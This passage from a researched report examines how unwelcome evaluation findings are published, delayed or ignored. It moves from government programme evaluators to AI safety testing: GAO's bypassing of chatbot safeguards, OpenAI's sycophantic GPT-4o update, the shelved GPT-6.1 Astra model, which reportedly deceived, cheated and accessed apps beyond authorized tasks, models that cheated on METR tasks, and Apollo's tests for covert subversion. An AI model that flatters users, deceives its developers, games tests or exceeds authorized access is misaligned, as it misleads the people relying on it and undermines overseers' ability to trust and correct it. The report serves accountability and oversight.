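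The Evidence Act requires agencies to have evaluation officers, but officials can leave the posts empty. In April 2025, the Data Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that promotes the use of government data, counted at least 17 vacancies in key positions under the Act.

The best-known federal evaluation office outside education was the Office of Planning, Research, and Evaluation (OPRE), in the health department. It managed many trials, including the Head Start trial. Under its agency's written policy, OPRE's director, a career official, decided when to publish a study, regardless of its findings. OPRE also reviewed more than 70 programs that send nurses or other visitors to new parents, and found that only 27 met its standards of evidence, though many of the others had presumably been telling funders that they worked.

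The Data Foundation's *Restructuring of ACF's Office of Planning, Research, and Evaluation (OPRE)* (2026) describes a February 2026 order by an assistant secretary, Alex Adams, to transfer OPRE's research to three offices that run programs. The foundation campaigned against the move and relied partly on confidential sources. It expected that even research ordered by Congress would need political appointees' approval. States that want exemptions from certain federal welfare rules have to evaluate the results, and OPRE used to check their study designs. Under the order, the offices that approve the exemptions would check them instead.

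OPRE's independence rested on a policy, so Adams could change it without Congress. The order gave staff 15 days to produce a plan and 30 days to start carrying it out. A government AI institute could lose its right to publish just as fast if that right appears only in its own policies.

### Rights that evaluators write into contracts

Evaluators outside government can protect themselves by refusing contracts that deny them the right to publish. MDRC, a nonprofit research organization, ran many of the randomized trials of American welfare programs. In the 1980s its clients included state governments whose programs it was testing. It insisted on the right to publish, according to *Fighting for Reliable Evidence*, a 2013 history by Judith Gueron, MDRC's former president, and Howard Rolston, a former federal official who oversaw welfare research.

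One of them was West Virginia, which required some welfare recipients to do unpaid work. Officials couldn't stop MDRC from reporting in 1986 that the requirement hadn't helped women on welfare find regular jobs. The state had very high unemployment at the time, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

An evaluator can get such a clause before a study starts, when the sponsor doesn't know the result and refusing a right to publish would look suspicious. The evaluator also has to be able to turn down the work. MDRC was in a good position to do so because the Ford Foundation was paying part of the cost of the state trials. A firm that depends on one agency for most of its income would find it much harder.

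If a contract doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish, the default may favor the sponsor. One standard US federal contract clause, for reports that the government orders for its own use, forbids the contractor to publish the data without written permission. Federal contracts also normally let the government end the work early for its own convenience. A right to publish doesn't prevent that, and it doesn't oblige the sponsor to hire the evaluator again. Guaranteeing renewal would be a mistake, because sponsors need a way to drop bad evaluators. Having many clients is probably an evaluator's best protection against losing one of them.

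### Britain's twelve-week rule

Under a British government protocol, departments should publish their social research, normally within 12 weeks of agreeing on the final version. The Ministry of Justice published its damaging evaluation of the prison sex offender program while this protocol was in force, but years after it first saw evidence of a problem.

The 12 weeks start only when the department agrees that a report is final, so the department in charge of Troubled Families could spend a year checking the results without breaking the 12-week rule. A deadline that ran from the evaluators' first full draft would be harder to avoid, though departments would need some way to extend it to correct serious errors. The protocol also isn't a law, and a department that misses the deadline pays no fine.

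The government doesn't appear to publish figures on how often departments meet the 12-week limit. The closest available figures cover whether evaluations are planned, and a publication rule can't help when they aren't. In 2021 the National Audit Office reported that in 2019 only 8% of the £432 billion of spending on major projects had robust evaluation plans, and 64% had no evaluation arrangements.

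Since 2024 Britain has also had an Evaluation Registry, where departments list planned, current and finished evaluations. Sedley found that most departments couldn't supply a list of their own research, and the registry should help with that. A member of parliament can now look up an evaluation and ask where the report is. But many American drug trials went unreported despite a public list and the threat of large fines, and the British registry has no comparable fines.

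### An evaluator that needed a constitutional amendment to close

Mexico gave its evaluator a stronger position with a 2004 law that set up CONEVAL, a council that measured poverty and evaluated social programs under a board with six academic researchers. CONEVAL was willing to criticize other parts of the government. In 2016 the national statistics institute, INEGI, published a survey in which the incomes of poor Mexicans had jumped by a third. INEGI said it had improved its measurements, but El Universal (2016) reported that CONEVAL publicly called the changes "irregular". If CONEVAL had kept quiet, the government could have announced a large fall in poverty that came from a new way of asking questions.

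CONEVAL kept publishing politically awkward figures under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in 2018. It reported that the number of Mexicans without access to health services had risen from about 20 million in 2018 to 50 million in 2022, although it also reported that poverty had fallen. López Obrador had replaced the council's longtime head, Gonzalo Hernández Licona, in 2019, soon after Hernández Licona publicly objected to budget cuts.

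In November 2024, Congress voted for a constitutional reform that closed several autonomous agencies, including CONEVAL. The lower house, the Cámara de Diputados (2025), voted 353 to 126 for the law that moved CONEVAL's work to INEGI. INEGI took over on July 17, 2025, and promised to observe "independence, objectivity, technical rigour, transparency, and replicability", according to LatinNews' *Mexico’s Inegi to measure poverty* (2025).

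Supporters could fairly point out that INEGI is also autonomous and has more data and staff than CONEVAL did. INEGI's first poverty figures, published in August 2025, showed a large fall. The Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia's *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI* (2025), a statement from a group of think tanks, praised the institute's professionalism but said that some indicators, including access to health care and water, weren't fully comparable with earlier years. There is no good evidence that INEGI has manipulated the figures.

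Mexico no longer has a separate official body whose job is to make the kind of objection CONEVAL made in 2016, because INEGI now both collects the income data and calculates the poverty rate. Program evaluation may suffer more than poverty measurement. Lara Caballero (2026), in *La implementación de la evaluación en México*, argues that the finance ministry had come to dominate evaluation and that evaluation now serves mainly to legitimize what the administration does.

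### Auditors who work for the legislature

GAO reports to Congress, so the agencies it examines can't edit its findings or hold them back. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. That independence let GAO count the Labor Department's late reports and back the evaluators of the anti-drug campaign. It also let GAO report on IES in December 2026 at the request of the senior minority member of a Senate committee, so even the party out of power could get an official account of what the Education Department had done.

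But GAO can only make recommendations. It advised IES to write a strategy and a workforce plan, but it cannot restart a canceled study. Its report came out more than a year and a half after the layoffs. Legislative auditors also usually take a program's goals as given. Britain's National Audit Office, for instance, may not question the merits of government policy.

An auditor also depends on the legislature it serves. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, although the cut didn't become law. The choice of a new comptroller general has since become contentious. The last one, Gene Dodaro, left office in 2025, and in September 2026 groups from across the political spectrum asked Congress to take over the appointment from the president, according to *Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head* (Newhouse, 2026).

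By law, a commission of congressional leaders suggests candidates to the president for head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Rush to Confirm a Top Watchdog*, an advocacy statement by the Project On Government Oversight, complains that in November 2026 the commission's ten members got 24 hours, over a holiday, to name three people. In *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, Heckman (2026) reported that a Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process.

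The nominee, Eric Ueland, joined the administration as a senior OMB official. GAO must tell Congress when the executive branch unlawfully withholds money, so Ueland could soon be judging former colleagues. A Senate committee advanced the nomination on December 1, the day GAO published its IES report, and Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, expected a final vote by the end of the year. Ueland may prove independent, since the 15-year term would outlast the president's, but a term that long would also make a partisan choice very hard to correct.

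### Which attacks each protection withstands

A government that dislikes its evaluators can edit a report, delay it, refuse to renew funding, dismiss the people in charge or abolish the office. The table ranks the arrangements by how many of these attacks they withstand. "Yes" means the officials responsible for a program can't carry out the attack on their own authority.

| Arrangement | Editing | Delay | Non-renewal | Dismissal | Abolition |
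|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative auditor (GAO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract right, evaluator with many clients (MDRC) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous agency (CONEVAL) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Right to publish in a statute (IES) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Agency policy (OPRE) | Until someone changes it | Until someone changes it | No | No | No |
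| British protocol and registry | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

Some of these ratings are judgment calls. IES gets "partly" for abolition because closing it takes an act of Congress, but the department removed nearly 90% of the staff without one. CONEVAL gets the same rating because closing it took a constitutional amendment, but the governing coalition had enough votes to pass one. MDRC's high position may be the most surprising, since a contract protects only one study at a time and the sponsor can end that study early. It ranks high because no minister can dismiss an outside organization's staff or close it down.

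Protections are harder to undo when more people have to agree, including some who don't run the program. An assistant secretary could reorganize OPRE with a memo, and OMB could rewrite its own standards. Weakening GAO requires Congress to cooperate, but that protects GAO only while enough members want to hear bad news about the president's programs.

None of these arrangements guarantees that a study will be finished. A public list of evaluations wouldn't have saved the ones at IES, but it would have shown immediately which had stopped. Instead, outsiders had to compile that record. FABBS credits two people with tracking the terminated contracts and grants: Rob Olsen of George Washington University and Betsy Wolf, who measured the gap between developers' studies and independent ones.

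### The case for keeping evaluators close

Protecting evaluators from managers may also make evaluations less useful to the managers, because an evaluator who rarely talks to them can spend four years on a question none of them asked. Adams argued that research improves when researchers sit inside program offices, and even the Data Foundation accepts that program staff know their subject and can help design a study. The Department of Education (2026) gave a similar reason for wanting changes at IES, calling for more practical and relevant research.

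There is little evidence on whether governments use findings more when evaluators work close to managers, because no government seems to have tested this by placing some evaluators near managers and others far away. The trials in American cities suggest that closeness isn't enough, since the cities didn't adopt most of the messages their own staff had helped design. But the cities mostly adopted changes to messages they were already sending, and an evaluator who works closely with a department is more likely to know which messages those are.

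Governments can get much of the benefit of having evaluators work closely with program managers without giving the managers control of the results. Managers can help choose the questions and set the timetable, while the evaluators decide on the methods and release the findings. OPRE worked roughly this way. Naomi Goldstein, who ran it from 2004 to 2022, said its staff had developed research questions with program offices "for decades". She objected to giving those offices control, because they "typically aim to speak with one voice", whatever the findings are. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a professor of social work, was less critical of the restructuring and didn't object in principle to tying research money more closely to an administration's priorities. An administration could do that and still leave the decision to publish with a career official. Managers who help choose the questions may still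 avoid the ones whose answers they fear.

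## What has happened to unwelcome AI safety findings

An AI company can't rewrite a report that an outside evaluator has already published, but it can ignore one. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public signs that companies or governments had acted on such reports. They collected 449 of them, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed them down in steps:

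1. They extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, the most advanced models of the time.
2. They kept the 211 findings that were unfavorable, came from evidence about an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard under the safety frameworks that developers themselves publish.
3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set beforehand, and 179 findings met them.
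4. For each of the 179, they searched for a specific and proportionate response from the company.

They found one for 25 findings and none for the other 154, or 86%.

### What the 86% measures

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. General promises to keep improving safety didn't count, and neither did repairs made quietly or announced without mentioning the evaluator. The 154 may also include some findings that drew a response the researchers considered too small for the risk.

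So the share of findings with a documented response depends on how many problems companies fix and on how often they publicly credit the evaluator when they do. If every documented response was a real fix, the 14% is the first share multiplied by the second. Many combinations give that result:

| Share of fixes that companies publicly credit | Share of problems they must have fixed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
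| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. The last row is hard to believe, but a company can have decent reasons not to credit an evaluator. Its lawyers may worry that an acknowledgment will look like an admission in court, and its security staff may not want to tell attackers which weakness they have just fixed. It may have fixed the problem before the evaluator published, or replaced the model. Companies also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

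Still, customers and regulators can't check a fix they can't see. A company could usually name the finding and say that it had dealt with the problem without describing the weakness. The Belfer Center researchers report limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can verify, but they don't claim that developers did nothing.

The study starts from published reports, so it leaves out findings that were never published. That could bias the result in either direction. If companies promptly fix problems that evaluators report privately and never publish, they are more responsive than the count suggests. If companies use their contracts to block the worst findings, the count misses the cases that matter most. Published reports can have gaps too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that METR, an independent evaluator, left some supporting context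 out of its public findings on Anthropic without marking each omission.

Governments also responded to few of the findings. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 unfavorable findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. Weiss's enlightenment theory would predict a low number, but under that theory officials may take five or ten years to respond, and the oldest findings in the sample were less than four years old.

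### A red-teaming report that stayed in the drawer

Some AI safety findings are never published. In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Researchers tried to make several AI systems misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and found 139 new ways to do it. *Wired* revealed in August 2025 that NIST had never published the resulting report.

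The participants had also tried NIST's own framework for managing AI risks and found some of its categories too loosely defined to use. The report was therefore awkward for its sponsor as well as for the companies whose products had shown faults.

Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told *Wired* that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back toward the end of Joe Biden's presidency, for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One of them said it had been hard to get papers out even under Biden. The sources disagreed about which subject was sensitive. Neither NIST nor its parent, the Commerce Department, answered *Wired*'s request for comment.

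On this evidence, the report was shelved and may have been suppressed, but suppression is unproven. If officials were nervous about the subject, they might have held back a favorable report too. An agency can also reasonably hesitate to publish advice about a framework that its next leaders plan to rewrite, and the new administration did order changes to the framework in a July 2025 policy plan. But the same plan called for a hackathon in which outside experts would test AI systems for weaknesses, much like the exercise whose results NIST already had.

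The companies had representatives in the exercise, so they probably learned about the faults in their own products. Other companies using the framework didn't have that chance. They were in a similar position to the prisons in Northern Ireland that kept running a course after officials in London had seen evidence against it.

### The testing center that stopped publishing

The US government's main tester of advanced models is a small center in the Commerce Department. Biden's administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. Under Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind submit models to it under voluntary agreements, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

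In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays the story from *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter.

The security argument has some merit. A hostile government might learn from a detailed report which model is most useful for breaking into computer networks, and what that model still gets wrong. But developers publish many such results when they launch a model, so withholding the government's conclusions adds less security than it might seem to. The center could also have published a short statement of each result and kept the details secret.

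The reported order covers welcome results as well as unwelcome ones, so it doesn't look like an attempt to hide one particular finding. In September 2025, the center had published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An administration competing with China had good reason to welcome that report, and a halt would prevent more like it.

But withholding every report still hides the worst results, and readers can't infer anything about a particular model from the fact that its report is missing.

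In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, an unusual request from a company the center tests. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the AP story, attributes this to two anonymous former officials.

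Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders think being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks Trump commissioned.

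The center also lacked a leader who could resist pressure. One director was hired and fired within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in since. An assistant secretary at least had to sign an order to break up the health department's evaluation office, whereas the testing center's reporting line apparently changed through an informal request.

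There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the center's findings. But while the center publishes nothing, readers can't compare a leaked draft with a final version, as they could with the Troubled Families evaluation.

### Tests that outsiders don't know about

Outsiders also know little about which models the government reviews. In early August the White House announced a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release, but described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews.

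Allen (2026) presents the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This is a strong claim about a scheme the group hasn't seen and the government calls voluntary. The group's request for a list of companies is easier to support. Security may justify keeping test methods secret, but the names of several companies with testing agreements are already public. Without a list of reviews, nobody can ask for a missing result, which is the problem Sedley found with British "ghost research".

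Developers can create the same uncertainty by saying nothing about their own tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results:

| Published safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
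| Test result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Test result for the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result that matched the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies may have tested many of these models privately. A count of releases can also overstate the lack of published results if a company releases several sizes of one model and tests only the largest. The figures show that a customer choosing among these models on launch day almost never had a published result to read, but they don't show how many bad results, if any, the companies hid.

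### Did the chatbots' safeguards fail?

People can disagree about how to describe an unwelcome finding even after it comes out. In spring 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced information that could help someone plan a feasible attack, each in less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the safeguards reacted in every case, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, and the investigators then got around them. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken.

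Journalists and GAO staff sometimes said that the safeguards had failed and sometimes that investigators had bypassed them. The summary of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) states that the guardrails "failed" to prevent investigators from developing detailed plans. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) states that investigators could bypass the safeguards. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of 11 outlets, notes that GAO's written report says only that the safeguards were triggered and then bypassed, while GAO's Kevin Walsh told reporters that they had "failed".

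Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader could take "failed" to mean that the chatbots answered at once, or "circumvented" to mean that it took an expert. The investigators used common techniques, according to GAO's report.

The difference matters because some people try harder than others to get around safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for dangerous help. After the first refusal, 900 give up, and 80 of the remaining 100 eventually succeed. The safeguards have stopped 92% of the people who tried, which is useful, but the 80 who got through are probably the most determined and therefore the most dangerous. Both figures are accurate, so a developer could truthfully cite the 92% and a critic the 80.

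GAO tested each platform only once, so its results don't show how the companies compare or how often an attempt would succeed. But the safeguards failed on all four platforms, which would happen only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) if each had an independent 50% chance of resisting. The safeguards were probably not reliable against people with the investigators' skill and patience.

The companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The point about layers is fair, because a company might detect a suspicious user and call the police even after its chatbot has answered, and a test of the answers alone wouldn't measure that.

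The claim that safeguards have improved since GAO's tests is harder to judge. It is the familiar argument that a program has changed since its evaluation. GAO removed the model details and specific results from its public report to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check whether a new safeguard addresses the weakness the investigators found. GAO did share its findings with companies that asked. It could now repeat the tests on current versions and publish only whether the safeguards held, which would not reveal its methods.

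### When users liked what testers doubted

In the next case, the evaluators worked for the developer, so their finding easily reached the decision-makers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and in May published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

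Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Managers gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The managers understandably discounted the warning. None of the testers had explicitly named flattery as the problem, and some were mainly concerned about tone and style. Most organizations would struggle to stop a launch over a few people's unease.

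The favorable numbers couldn't have detected the model's flattery. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a model that flatters them will do well when a company asks whether they like it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it thinks weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. The defenders of D.A.R.E. also cited satisfaction as evidence of success, but parents' gratitude didn't cause children to use drugs, whereas ChatGPT users' approval probably helped to create the problem and then helped to hide it.

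Waiting would likely have done little harm, since the update was one in a series, and a week might have been enough to find a way to measure what made the testers uneasy. OpenAI promised afterward to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the users' ratings were good.

The company deserves credit for publishing an account that made its managers look bad, but it did so after users had noticed the flattery and complained. If the fault had been harder to spot, outsiders might never have heard about the testers' doubts.

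### A bad result that stopped a launch

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

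*The Wall Street Journal* had described more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up something of commercial value because of an unwelcome internal finding, which we would not expect from the theories of trapped administrators and self-interested advocates.

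OpenAI stopped this launch but went ahead with the GPT-4o update, even though the update would have been much cheaper to delay. The form of the evidence may explain the difference better than cost does. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression, while the alignment tests produced results that managers could compare with a standard. OpenAI had also been embarrassed once and had promised to block launches in such cases, so it may have learned from its mistake.

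Other explanations are possible. Customers don't want a model that uses their apps without permission, so acting on the safety finding also partly served the company's commercial interests. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and could keep selling it. By November it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). And the decision came in a month of alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, when Trump was asking companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. OpenAI might have tolerated a bad result more easily if the subject had drawn less attention and the month had brought fewer alarming reports.

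Outsiders also can't tell from one canceled launch how often OpenAI bases release decisions on test results. They would need to know how the models it did release scored on the same tests, and whether the standard had changed.

A week or so later, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

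Robinson was well placed to see what happened to findings between the tests and the published text. But "broken" is a judgment about a culture, and it doesn't identify a result that OpenAI hid or softened. People who resign in protest may also see the worst in their former employer. OpenAI could point to GPT-6.1 Astra as recent evidence for its reply, and it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Both accounts could be right, because a company can stop one clearly faulty model and still make life difficult for employees who raise less obvious problems.

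### Where each finding lost force

Sorted by the stages of an evaluation, the cases fall mostly at the end of the process:

| Finding | Stage at which it lost force | What happened to it | How outsiders learned of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's red-teaming exercise | Release | Shelved | Anonymous sources talked to a reporter |
| The testing center's capability reports | Release | Withheld under a reported general order | Anonymous sources talked to a reporter |
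| GAO's covert chatbot tests | Interpretation, if at all | Published, then described in two ways | GAO published its report |
| Testers' doubts about GPT-4o | Action | Discounted | OpenAI explained itself after users complained |
| 154 findings by outside evaluators | Action, in an unknown share of cases | No adequate response on the public record | Researchers searched for responses |
| Alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Stopped the launch | Press reports, which OpenAI confirmed |

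No case appears at the first three stages (question, access and measurement), where losses leave little trace.

The two findings that were lost at the release stage both belonged to the government, while the known failure at OpenAI came at the action stage. But withheld findings are easier to discover at a federal agency than at a company, so these cases don't show that companies are more open. Members of Congress can question an agency, and groups like Protect Democracy can sue it for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover private companies. If a developer quietly put aside one of its own findings, outsiders would probably hear about it only if an employee told them.

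## The terms on which outsiders now evaluate AI models

In 2026 several developers let outside evaluators in to look for problems, so that the public would depend less on employees to reveal them. The nonprofit METR examined unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring, and by October six of its staff were working at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. The companies did this voluntarily, so what the public learns depends mostly on the terms they accepted.

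### Three agreements, clause by clause

The spring pilot assessed the risks from AI agents that the four companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot's terms unusually frankly. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and on November 5 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

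The third agreement is between OpenAI and Apollo Research, one of the four groups OpenAI signed with on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice.

| Clause | METR's spring pilot, four companies | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
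|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no payment, but companies supply access and free use of their models | Same | — |
| Who sets the questions | METR, after working out the process with company staff | METR | The agreement lists four claims for Apollo to assess |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Test scores, training metrics and staff time, but no use of unreleased models | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
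| Approval of the report | None | None over the main conclusions | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Disclosure of redactions | Only where METR judged them highly relevant | METR could say that they happened and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
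| Exit | Silent, until a company approved the use of its information | Hard to hide after October 15, when Anthropic announced that METR would publish | Hard to hide, since OpenAI announced the work |
| What staff say | The company could redact it if it wasn't public | Same | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |

(The dash marks a point missing from Mowshowitz's summary of Apollo's terms.)

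The removal of the approval clause is the clearest improvement. Some of METR's earlier arrangements had required it to submit reports to the company for approval. Under the pilot, companies got a courtesy draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections, but they couldn't stop the report. MDRC insisted on much the same right to publish when it tested state welfare programs, and so could release results that state officials didn't like.

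The clause on questions gets less attention, although a problem can be missed with the least notice when the questions are chosen. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' aims. If none of them covers the most serious problem, Apollo could do excellent work and still miss it. METR's new assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), although METR can set its own priorities within it. These limits are sensible for a first attempt, and the largest run is a good place to start. Apollo also promises to list the questions it couldn't assess, which would at least show readers the gaps.

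Developers have written more about how to test than about who controls the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on measurement and describes a case in which METR first estimated that a model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about six after finding that some successes came from cheating. Publishing such corrections is good practice, but the playbook sets no terms for payment, redaction, approval or exit, so a developer could follow all of it and still suppress the report.

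### A company that leaves before publication

METR says that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", mainly because any company could have left without METR announcing it. Companies could leave for any reason until they approved the use of their non-public information.

Suppose five developers join a study of how well they monitor their own AI agents. Their systems catch 90%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 40% of planted misbehavior, an average of 77%. If the developer that scored 40% withdraws, the published average rises to 86%. Every number in the report is accurate, but readers think the industry is safer than it is, and they don't know that the worst performer took part.

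Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, and the four companies that stayed are among the largest in the field. METR also had a practical reason to offer the exit, because companies were sharing more than before in a process with no established template, and a pilot that nobody joined would have revealed nothing. Still, when a company can leave silently, outsiders can't tell whether it left or never joined. The same kind of doubt protects silent sponsors in the disclosure model.

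An evaluator can easily make withdrawals visible by publishing a list of participants on the first day. A company can still leave, but people will ask why. Public announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI already provide some of this visibility, but a standing list would be more reliable because a company can choose not to issue a press release.

### When the evaluator needs the relationship

METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

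Leaving out a claim you can't defend is normally good practice. Whether it was here depends on whether METR would have been equally strict with a flattering claim, and its statement doesn't show that. Avoiding comparisons does more definite harm. Schools choosing a drug program needed the comparison that the National Institute of Justice left out of its D.A.R.E. summary. A customer choosing between two AI models, or a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, needs comparisons too.

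METR has nevertheless published criticism that a company probably didn't welcome. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

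Anthropic planned changes to its report, so METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR published both reviews and advised readers to start with the original. This is a good safeguard against drafts being gradually softened, because readers can see what the evaluator thought before the sponsor responded.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

The November report on Anthropic is a harder test, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching its highest-level conclusions. METR could share those conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

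Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing information that could speed up AI research would work against that. Anthropic would also have had a commercial reason to keep the same information from competitors. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, because both would lead to the same redactions.

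The missing evidence matters more than usual because experts could reasonably disagree about what it shows. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Brinsa reports that the team wasn't unanimous and wouldn't have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. One estimate based on test scores put it at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Critics of METR's estimate have much less evidence to work with than critics of the Upward Bound trial, who could examine how it weighted its 67 projects and propose another way.

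Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had argued for publishing the evidence behind such judgments in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity but describing METR's work from the inside. If evaluators share only their overall judgment, outsiders can't tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and developers can safely pick the friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions. The November report falls well short of Cotra's standard, although METR's readers at least know by how much.

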